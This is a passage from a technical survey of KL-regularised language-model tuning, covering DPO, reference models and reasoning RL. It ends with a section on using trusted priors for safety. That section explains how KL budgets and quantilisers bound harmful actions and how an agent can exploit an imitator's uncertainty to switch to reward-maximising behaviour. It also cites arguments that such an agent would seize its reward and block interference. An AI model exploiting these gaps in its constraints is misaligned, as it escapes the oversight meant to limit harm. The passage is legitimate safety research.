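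The direction of the divergence can also make a limited model lose answers. Tuning minimises KL(π||π*), which heavily penalises a model for producing responses that the target makes very unlikely, but penalises it much less for leaving out some good responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests minimising KL(p||π) instead, where p is the prior with all incorrect answers removed. KL(π||p) would be infinite, because a language model gives every response some probability, including the incorrect answers that p excludes.

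Other researchers keep the target but replace the penalty KL(π||π0) with KL(π0||π). *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a model tuned with the usual penalty solved problems in a single style, while one tuned with the swapped penalty used several. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the swapped penalty, like the usual one, keeps the prior's odds between answers with equal rewards. If the answers had exactly equal rewards, the extra variety must have come from the training process rather than from a more varied optimum.

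Some methods do have an optimum that is less varied than the prior. In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate what it would have written after being shown a correct answer. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, this changes the odds between two correct answers, A and B, by a factor that depends on how much the demonstrations favour each. If seeing the demonstrations makes A three times as likely relative to B, on average, the optimum at β = 0.1 has odds of about 54 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. In a simulation with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, ordinary KL-regularised training covered both regions at every positive β, while self-distillation collapsed onto one of them at every β. The ordinary method's success suggests that training can reach its optimum in a small problem, even though GX-Chen and colleagues' language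 model did not.

The objective is more clearly responsible when people disagree. If 60% of people prefer B to A, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the prior gives A and B equal probability and β = 0.1, the tuned model then gives B 58 times as often as A, or about 98% of the time. At β = 1, it would reproduce the 60–40 split. Without the KL penalty, it would never give A. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard tuning can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude.

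Researchers disagree about whether the penalty helps variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as a common way to preserve variety, but also cites earlier work that attributes the loss of variety to it. Both views can be right, because the penalty combines the two bonuses from the opening section, one for entropy and one for responses that the prior makes likely.

In the tied example, the policy would choose A and B equally often with only the entropy bonus, and would always choose A with only the bonus for likely responses. With both bonuses, the odds stay at 20 to 1.

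*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes weighting the two bonuses separately. With a weight of α on entropy and γ on the prior, the optimal policy is proportional to π0(y)^(γ/α) exp(r(y)/α). If γ is half of α, the odds of A to B fall from 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. The disadvantage is that nonsense also becomes more likely. A response that is a million times rarer than A under the prior becomes only a thousand times rarer, before accounting for its lower reward.

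### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, tunes a model on people's comparisons without training a reward model first. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out the derivation. It starts with the usual assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in their rewards:

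P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy, as in the opening section, gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt x but not on the response, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Replacing π* with the model in training, π, gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π(y₁|x)/π0(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x)/π0(y₂|x) ) )

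DPO adjusts π to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. The model therefore has an implied reward of β log(π/π0), up to a constant for each prompt. The comparisons determine how far the model should move from its prior, so the same comparisons lead to different models when the prior changes. The table uses β = 0.1 and again assumes that 60% of people prefer B.

| Prior odds of A to B | Trained odds of A to B | Probability of B |
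|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 58 | 98% |
| 20 to 1 | 1 to 2.9 | 74% |
| 400 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 | 13% |

All three models have learned the same implied rewards, which rank B above A, but the third still usually gives A. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found this pattern in a real model, Mistral 7B. At β = 0.1, its implied reward ranked 72% of new pairs correctly, but the model gave the better response a higher probability in only 50% of them. At β = 0.005, the figures were 77% and 70%. Long responses can have very lopsided prior odds, which may explain why reversing them took a small β.

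The implied reward is also undefined for any response with zero prior probability, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes it as poorly calibrated where the prior probability is small. If the data contain only one person's verdict on each pair, widening the gap between the two responses' implied rewards always improves the fit, whatever β is. The KL penalty then can't guarantee that the model stays near its prior, and how far the model moves depends heavily on when training stops.

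### Removing or replacing the reference model

In DPO, the reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model before tuning. Liu and colleagues tested other reference models with two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and Tulu 2. They trained on about 64,000 comparisons and measured how often GPT-4 rated the tuned model's response above its own, correcting for length.

They first varied β with the normal reference. Mistral scored 14.0% at β = 0.1, 16.3% at 0.01 and 12.4% at 0.005. Tulu did best at 0.02 and broke down completely at 0.005. Both models did better when the penalty was weak enough to let them move away from the prior, but too weak a penalty made training unstable.

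Next, they removed the reference from Mistral's objective. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, which amounts to using a uniform prior over texts. The best score fell to 12.8%, and the average response grew from 359 to 745 tokens. A uniform prior gives long and short responses the same probability, whereas the usual reference had learned from real text when to stop.

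Another reference, which scored responses without the prompt, reached 13.6%, with an average length of 389 tokens. That prior can't favour relevant answers, but it still contains information about what text normally looks like, much as the robots' priors contained information about walking but not about the goal.

Finally, they used two stronger models as references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which itself scores 20.6%, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.4%. The table gives the best score across values of β.

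| Model | Before tuning | Own copy as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama 3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

Using Mistral-Instruct as the reference improved Mistral considerably but left Tulu worse than before tuning. Llama 3 was the strongest reference but made little difference to either model. With about 800 test prompts, changes of less than a point could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu derives from an earlier Llama. Two models and two references are too few to test this explanation properly.

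In theory, similarity should not matter, because the optimal policy depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on the model's starting weights. Mistral and Tulu should therefore have reached the same policy when they shared a reference, β and data, provided that both could represent it. Their best scores with Mistral-Instruct as the reference were 20.3% and 7.9%, so at least one was far from the optimum. DPO also directly constrains only the responses in its data, so its effect on other responses depends on the model.

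Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, make the reference from the model itself. They tune a model once, use the result as the reference, and then tune the original model again on the same comparisons. They explain the benefit through the weight that each comparison receives in training:

σ( β log( π0(y⁺)/π0(y⁻) ) − β log( π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) ) )

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. With the usual reference, the two terms cancel at the start and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. With a tuned reference, comparisons that the reference has already learned get more weight. If the reference favours the preferred response by 20 nats more than the model does, the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.88. If it favours the other response by the same margin, the weight is 0.12.

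Across four models, the second round raised scores on the same benchmark by an average of 2.5 points. Training for longer with the original reference did not have this effect. For one Llama model, DPO scored 36.3% after one pass through the data and 35.2% after two, while the new method scored 39.3%. The reference worked less well when it was trained on different comparisons. With the data split in half, a reference trained on the other half raised the score by 1.3 points in one case and lowered it by 0.1 in the other.

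Here too the gain seems to come from training rather than from a better optimum. If the first round reaches its optimum with penalty strength β₁, the new reference is proportional to π0 exp(r/β₁). A second round at β₂ then has the optimum

π0(y) exp( r(y)/β₁ + r(y)/β₂ ) / Z

A single round with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ would give the same result. For the Llama model, both rounds used 0.05, which is equivalent to one round with β = 0.025. Pan and colleagues had already searched for the best β in a single round, trying both 0.01 and 0.05, and had chosen 0.05. The same algebra applies when developers keep resetting the reference to the current model, so each reset weakens the influence of the original prior.

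Pan and colleagues' results also complicate the case for having a reference model. SimPO, which has no reference model, beat DPO on both models that had received only basic fine-tuning, by 13.1% to 10.5% and 34.7% to 24.8%. DPO was slightly ahead on the two models that were already well-trained assistants. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length and requires a minimum margin between the better and worse responses. Dividing by length may do part of what the reference model did in Liu and colleagues' test, where removing the reference model doubled response length.

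A developer who can't decide on one reference can combine several, as a method called MRPO does. If the penalty is a weighted average of the divergences from each reference, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to one, the effective prior is proportional to

π₁(y)^w₁ π₂(y)^w₂ ⋯

If one reference gives odds of 20 to 1 for A over B, the other gives 5 to 1 for B over A, and the weights are equal, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for A. Any single reference can rule out a response by giving it zero probability, even if all the others give it high probability. Averaging the probabilities themselves would avoid this, since a response would then need nonzero probability under only one reference.

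## Language models trained to reason: whether reward can overcome a low prior

A computer can check the answers to many maths problems and programming tasks, so developers can train a language model on them without a reward model. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to train models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The prior policy, which is the model before this training, may answer a hard problem correctly only once in thousands or millions of attempts.

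### What the formula allows

Suppose the starting model solves a problem with probability p. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β), leaves incorrect responses as they were, and rescales. Adding up the correct responses gives the new success rate:

q = p exp(1/β) / ( p exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

This adds 1/β to the log-odds of success on every problem. At β = 0.1, the odds of success rise about 22,000-fold, which takes a success rate of one in a thousand to 96% and a rate of one in a million to 2.2%. A rate of zero stays at zero. By the rule for ties, a method that accounts for 1% of the starting model's correct solutions also accounts for 1% of the trained model's correct solutions.

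Some developers use a much smaller β. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried 0.001, which multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1,000). Suppose a problem has a single correct response of 1,000 tokens, and the starting model picks each token with probability one half. The response then has a log-probability of −693, so the reward outweighs the prior by about 307 nats, and the optimal policy gives this response practically every time. If training reached its optimum, reward could overcome almost any prior probability above zero.

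### Replacing the prior with the trained model

Developers can also make the trained model the new prior and train again. The previous section's algebra for two rounds of preference tuning extends to any number. Let π_k be the policy after k rounds at the same β, each of which reaches its optimum. If π_k is proportional to π0 exp(kr/β), as it is for k = 1, the next round multiplies it by exp(r/β) once more. By induction, for every k,

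π_k(y) = π0(y) exp( k r(y)/β ) / Z_k

So k rounds at penalty strength β give the same policy as one round at β/k. At β = 0.1, the success rate on the problem that starts at one in a million rises to 2.2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second. However many rounds are run, a response with zero probability under the initial policy still has zero probability.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, applied this algebra to a nine-billion-parameter model that learned to choose the next step in two simple tasks. They trained it for eight rounds at β = 0.375, refreshing the prior between rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the final policy would have matched that of a single round at β = 0.047. The model's behaviour fitted a β three to three and a half times larger than that, so training moved the policy less than it would have if every round had reached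 its optimum.

The best-known use of such resets is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that training with a fixed prior stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty grows until it dominates the objective. ProRL periodically replaces the prior with a recent copy of the model, which returns the penalty to zero.

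That copy is usually not an optimal policy, so a reset can also preserve mistakes. If training has accidentally pushed a correct solution from 1% down to one in a billion, a fixed prior would pull it back up, however slowly, but a reset makes one in a billion the new prior probability.

If only the policy that generates the training responses is replaced and the prior stays fixed, the success rate settles above the prior's instead of climbing with every round. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses this case for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that draws several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

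### Why a rare solution may never be found

A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash*), so probabilities of exactly zero are rare. They occur when sampling is restricted, for example by a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens.

But a positive probability may still be too low for training to find the response. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and GRPO draws responses in groups of eight, only about one group in 125,000 contains a correct response. In all the other groups every response earns 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) stresses that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no signal. Shan Yang (2026) reports in *What Outcome RL Buys* that, in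 a small run with an eight-billion-parameter model, reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a correct response to it.

Even with exact gradients, the optimiser would limit progress. For a problem with one correct and one incorrect response, and a model that stores an adjustable score for each, ordinary gradient training raises the success rate p at a speed proportional to p²(1 − p)². The time to reach one half is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the starting success rate, so starting from one in a million takes about 1,000 times as long as starting from one in a thousand. In the formula for the optimal policy, reaching one half from the lower starting rate only requires doubling 1/β, from 6.9 to 13.8.

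Real models also use the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem changes the answers to others. This can make a rare solution much more likely. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, so the whole solution succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time, although the model may never have produced it before. This is a reason to start with easier problems, as a curriculum does. The formula for q leaves out this effect because it treats each problem separately. Shared parameters can also make the model worse at problems it could already solve.

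### The dispute in 2025

Researchers usually measure what a model can solve with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. For a single problem, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one response is correct. With 256 attempts, a success rate of 1% gives a pass@k of 92%, and a rate of 0.01% gives 2.5%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures the share of problems a model can solve at all within k attempts.

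Yue and colleagues compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. They concluded that training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, an effect many papers call sharpening.

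The formula doesn't predict this reversal. Under it, the optimal policy has a higher success rate than the starting model on every problem the starting model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so pass@k should rise for every k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for training, that no problem's success rate would fall if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient. So a trained model that falls behind the starting model at large k has not reached the optimum for each problem, and we can't attribute its lower pass@k to the KL-regularised objective alone.

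One objection to the measure is that, with hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that RLVR then helps at every k. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, though. They found the same reversal in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test. They also read the solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

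Another reply was that the training had been too short. ProRL argued that prolonged training with resets expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested two versions of the ProRL model against its starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task.

On about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance affects both counts, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may miss it in any given test. But chance doesn't explain why the losses were more than three times the gains. On one graph-colouring task, the first version raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, yet both it and the starting model solved every question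 within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the first version still solved more questions than the starting model at the largest budget, which is evidence that training somewhat expanded the set of questions the model could solve. ProRL changes several parts of the training at once, so the comparison can't show whether the resets caused the losses.

Training a model on solutions it did not generate avoids the sampling problem. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k. Wu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning, using the same dataset for both. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's pass@256 on Minerva from 63% to 67%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55%. However, reinforcement learning gave better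 results on the first attempt, with 41% correct compared with 36% for supervised fine-tuning.

### The evidence from 2026

In October 2025, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* still described the evidence as "sharply divided". Since then, researchers have found that both sides were partly right. RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. It also helps the model solve some problems it had very rarely solved before, but makes it stop solving others. Whether the losses outweigh the gains at large k depends on the model and the training.

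Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined the reversals with stricter statistics. In nine public models tested under the usual limits on response length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one reversal narrowly passed the test, and it failed after a correction for multiple comparisons. Length limits also distorted the results, because starting models tend to give long-winded responses and a response cut off before its answer counts as wrong. One model showed no reversal at a limit of 8,000 tokens, a statistically uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

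On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the results differed between models:

| Trained model | Lead over starting model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Statistically supported reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
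| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Two problems from a maths competition show how far training can depart from the formula. The starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, so the formula gives both the same new success rate. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, training raised the success rate on hard problems. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It still failed most of these when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

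Chen Yang's suggested explanation is that training raises the prior's probabilities to a power above one, as well as rewarding correct answers. Suppose ten correct responses have a probability of 1% each. In one problem, the other 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong responses, while in another it is all on a single wrong response. If training squares these probabilities and then applies the reward at β = 0.25, the success rate rises from 10% to 86% in the first problem and falls to 6% in the second. An ordinary KL penalty leaves the power at one in the optimal policy, so this extra sharpening would have to come from something else, such as training reinforcing the responses the model produces often.

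Liu shows how losses can instead arise when a model has to use the same mix of strategies on every problem. Suppose a model has two strategies and uses each half the time. Strategy A solves 80% of problems and B solves the other 20%, so every problem has a success rate of 50%. The optimal shared mix at β = 0.13 uses A 99% of the time. This raises accuracy from 50% to 79% but lowers pass@100 from almost 100% to 93%, because B's problems now have a success rate of only 1%. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in accuracy lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

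The theorem doesn't justify the broader conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", because it assumes a fixed set of strategies, used in the same proportions on every problem. A model that could distinguish the problems suited to B could keep using B on them and lose nothing. Real models do distinguish between problems, though imperfectly, and may learn to combine old steps in new ways.

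*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that training can enable a model to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%, so further training on it can't raise pass@256 much but can still narrow the model's range. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, accuracy on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

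Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early on, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. They score wrong answers −1 instead of 0, so a group of eight failures may still push the model away from the answers it tried. These results don't show that reward overcame a prior of zero, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and the formula would allow large gains on that problem.

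Shan Yang found less expansion in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including a later version of ProRL. Yang counted a problem as newly solved if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of four physics and maths sets. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the length limit or being right more often after finishing. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five still showed a real difference in physics after further sampling and reading.

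*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that training changes the model's final output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. All these experiments used fairly small models, and many of the training runs were short, so we can't infer from them how much a larger model would gain from much longer training on more varied tasks.

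### Rewarding success in several attempts

The losses have led some researchers to change the objective. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separating three goals: preserving rare correct solutions, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones. In its experiments with one model family, most of the proposed method's gain came from retaining the ability to solve problems that the starting model solved only occasionally.

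Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, work out what happens if the agent maximises pass@k minus the usual KL penalty. The optimal policy keeps its exponential form, but each problem now has its own penalty strength:

effective β = β / ( k (1 − q)^(k−1) )

where q is again the success rate after training. For a problem that remains hard, this is close to β/k. For one the model solves reliably it is very large, so the prior stays almost unchanged. The table compares the optimal success rates for β = 0.1.

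| Success rate before training | After, rewarding single attempts | After, rewarding pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 31% |
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | 56% |

With pass@8 as the reward, the agent gains little by improving its success rate on a problem it will probably solve within eight attempts anyway. Matrenok and colleagues show that developers can get the same optimum from ordinary training by setting β separately for each problem, based on the starting model's success rate. Setting β this way changes the optimal policy but doesn't make it easier to reach, because a model that solves a problem one time in a million still produces almost no correct responses to learn from.

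### Training without the KL term

Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms without the KL term, to avoid constraining what the model could learn. The objective is then expected reward alone, and every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. The formula for π* no longer applies, and the objective doesn't favour the prior's mix of correct solutions or restore a solution that training has made rare.

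The starting model still has a large influence, because it supplies the first responses and training can reinforce only what the current model samples. In the idealised case where each training step maximises reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the current policy, this influence takes the same mathematical form as before. By the replacement proof, the policy after k steps is π0 exp(kr/β), rescaled. Taking k steps is therefore equivalent to taking one step with penalty coefficient β/k, so stopping early keeps the model closer to where it started. Ordinary gradient training doesn't follow this path exactly, since it can widen the gap between two equally good answers, as in the previous section.

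Methods published in 2026 differ on whether to keep the KL term. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) penalises divergence from a reference policy and can also train on solutions from outside the model. Zhang keeps a KL term but measures it from the recent copy of the model that generated the training responses, so the term doesn't tie the policy to a fixed starting model. Matrenok and colleagues keep a fixed reference, and note that some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. These research methods don't show what the companies with the strongest models use.

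Keeping the KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a model retains its rare solutions. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, accuracy hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower than without it. Chen Yang trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, one with a weak KL penalty. All four fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. Neither experiment tested a strong penalty, which would protect rare solutions better but also limit how much the model could improve on them.

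## A trusted policy as prior: whether closeness to it keeps an agent safe

In most of the cases so far, designers used the prior to help an agent earn reward or to preserve variety. They also use it to protect against a flawed reward, under which the highest-scoring actions may be harmful. A designer may hope to avoid those actions by keeping the agent close to a policy that people already trust. A trusted policy takes harmful actions very rarely or never, so the protection depends on how much the agent can raise their probability.

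### What a budget in nats guarantees

Suppose that a harmful event has probability ε under the prior and p under the agent's policy. Treating everything else that could happen as a single alternative can't increase a KL divergence, so

KL(π||π0) ≥ p log( p/ε ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − ε) )

The right side is at least p ln(1/ε) − ln 2, because the entropy of a two-way outcome never exceeds ln 2. An agent with a budget of b nats therefore satisfies

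p ≤ (b + ln 2)/ln(1/ε)

For an event with a prior probability of one in a billion and a budget of 10 nats, the bound is about 0.52, and an agent can almost reach it. If the harmful event were the only one that earned reward, the optimal agent would use its whole budget on it and cause it 52% of the time. With 21 nats, it could cause the event every time. To keep the probability below 1%, the designer would have to cut the budget to 0.15 nats, which leaves little room for any improvement.

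A fixed penalty can give a better guarantee. If the highest and lowest total rewards differ by R, the optimal policy multiplies the prior probability of any action by at most exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so an action with a prior probability of one in a billion stays below one in 45,000. But if R is 3, the factor is about ten trillion, and the bound on that action's probability exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The designer therefore has to know how much reward a harmful action could earn.

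### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits this factor directly. It ranks actions by reward, keeps the best ones until their prior probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to the prior. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of what the trusted policy would do. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as under the prior, so an event with prior probability ε can have a probability of at most ε/q.

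A quantiliser's divergence from its prior is ln(1/q), so 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000. The one-in-a-billion event then has a probability of at most about 0.00002, compared with 0.52 under the same KL budget. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π0, which grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio and subtracts one, so it penalises large increases more heavily. The table shows the highest probability a harmful event can reach under each kind of limit, with the limits set so that the same quantiliser just meets all of them.

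| Prior probability of the event | KL of 10 nats | Chi-squared of about 22,000 | Quantiliser with q of about 1/22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| One in a billion | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| One in a trillion | 0.39 | 0.0001 | 0.00000002 |

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The paper's abstract describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If trusted traders cause an average of $1 of unmeasured harm per day, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses a whole day's trading at once causes at most $100 of such harm per day on average, however badly its reward describes what people want.

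No rule that keeps every possible harm within 1/q times its level under the prior earns more reward than a quantiliser. Such a rule can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. Within that limit, an agent earns the most by multiplying the probabilities of the best actions by 1/q and dropping the rest, which is what a quantiliser does.

The same limit applies to rare actions that are very good. If the trusted policy would find a brilliant solution once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 finds it at most once in a thousand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that methods that limit the amount of optimisation are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they will probably reduce performance significantly. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. An agent that quantilises ten successive choices separately, with q = 0.1 each time, can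 make a particular ten-step plan ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted policy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to drawing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The draw is safe even if nobody can recognise the rotten apple, but somebody has to know that the heap is mostly sound. The essay therefore raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

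### An imitation is not the person

The usual way to get a trusted prior is to train a model to imitate people. The model is then the prior, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy close to the model isn't necessarily close to the people's own policy.

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and an imitation of them presses it 1% of the time. Training an imitation minimises KL(person||imitation), which is only 0.01 nats here, so the imitation looks excellent by that measure. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from its prior but infinite divergence from the person. An agent allowed 5 nats of divergence from the imitation could press the button every time. So could a quantiliser with q = 0.01, because its limit of ε/q uses the imitation's probability of pressing the button as ε, not the person's.

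In a new situation, a careful imitator is uncertain about what the person would do, so it spreads its probability over many actions. Some of these are actions the person would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can choose them. The robot priors that were overconfident away from their demonstrations had the opposite fault, since they gave too little probability to unfamiliar actions.

### Why careful imitation leaves an opening

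Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an ideal imitator, which uses a theory of prediction called Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computable model of how the person acts. It gives a model whose program is ℓ bits long an initial weight of 2^−ℓ, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person. The agent maximises a utility function under a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over its lifetime. The proof goes roughly as follows:

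1. Take an event E that has never happened before and that a short program can recognise.
2. For every model of the person, construct a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to pursuing high utility. Its program is Δ bits longer, because it has to specify E, the utility function, a target level of utility and the switch.
3. Until E happens, the two models fit the data equally well, so observing the person can't change the ratio between their weights. The second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
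4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives a share of at least 2^−Δ to the possibility that the person will now pursue high utility. An agent that does so diverges from the imitator by less than Δ bits, or Δ ln 2 nats.

If Δ is 20, this share is about one in a million and the switch uses less than 14 nats, however long the agent acts afterwards. The divergence doesn't keep growing because each step of the new behaviour is evidence for the models that predicted it, so the imitator gives the next such step a higher probability. The agent can also save its budget by imitating the person until E happens.

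The bound doesn't depend on how long the imitator observed the person. With more data, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, but new ones keep turning up. The arrival of the trillionth time step, for example, is unprecedented when it happens and takes very few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

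The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal utility lies within a modest KL budget, but it doesn't show that such a policy is harmful. To support the claim of harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that an agent could secure nearly maximal reward only by taking control of the reward and preventing people from interfering.

Δ also need not be small. It includes the length of a program that computes the target utility multiplied by the probability of the history so far, a quantity that Cohen and colleagues admit is hard to interpret. Rounding the product keeps the program manageable. For a history with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, a number within 0.1% of the required product takes about 40 bits, or 28 nats. A budget of 10 or 20 nats might therefore still prevent the switch unless the history has some simpler pattern.

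Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could do something disastrous 1% of the time even if its prior were the trusted person's exact policy and the person would never do it. A finite KL limit would at least prevent this, because it rules out any action that has zero probability under the prior. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected utility.

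### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether a real language model leaves a similar opening, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, as the prior. Their agent played a teacher, and the unmodified Mixtral played a student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

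They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Either it prevented the agent from learning, or the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered. So they built the agent to stay within a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats during training.

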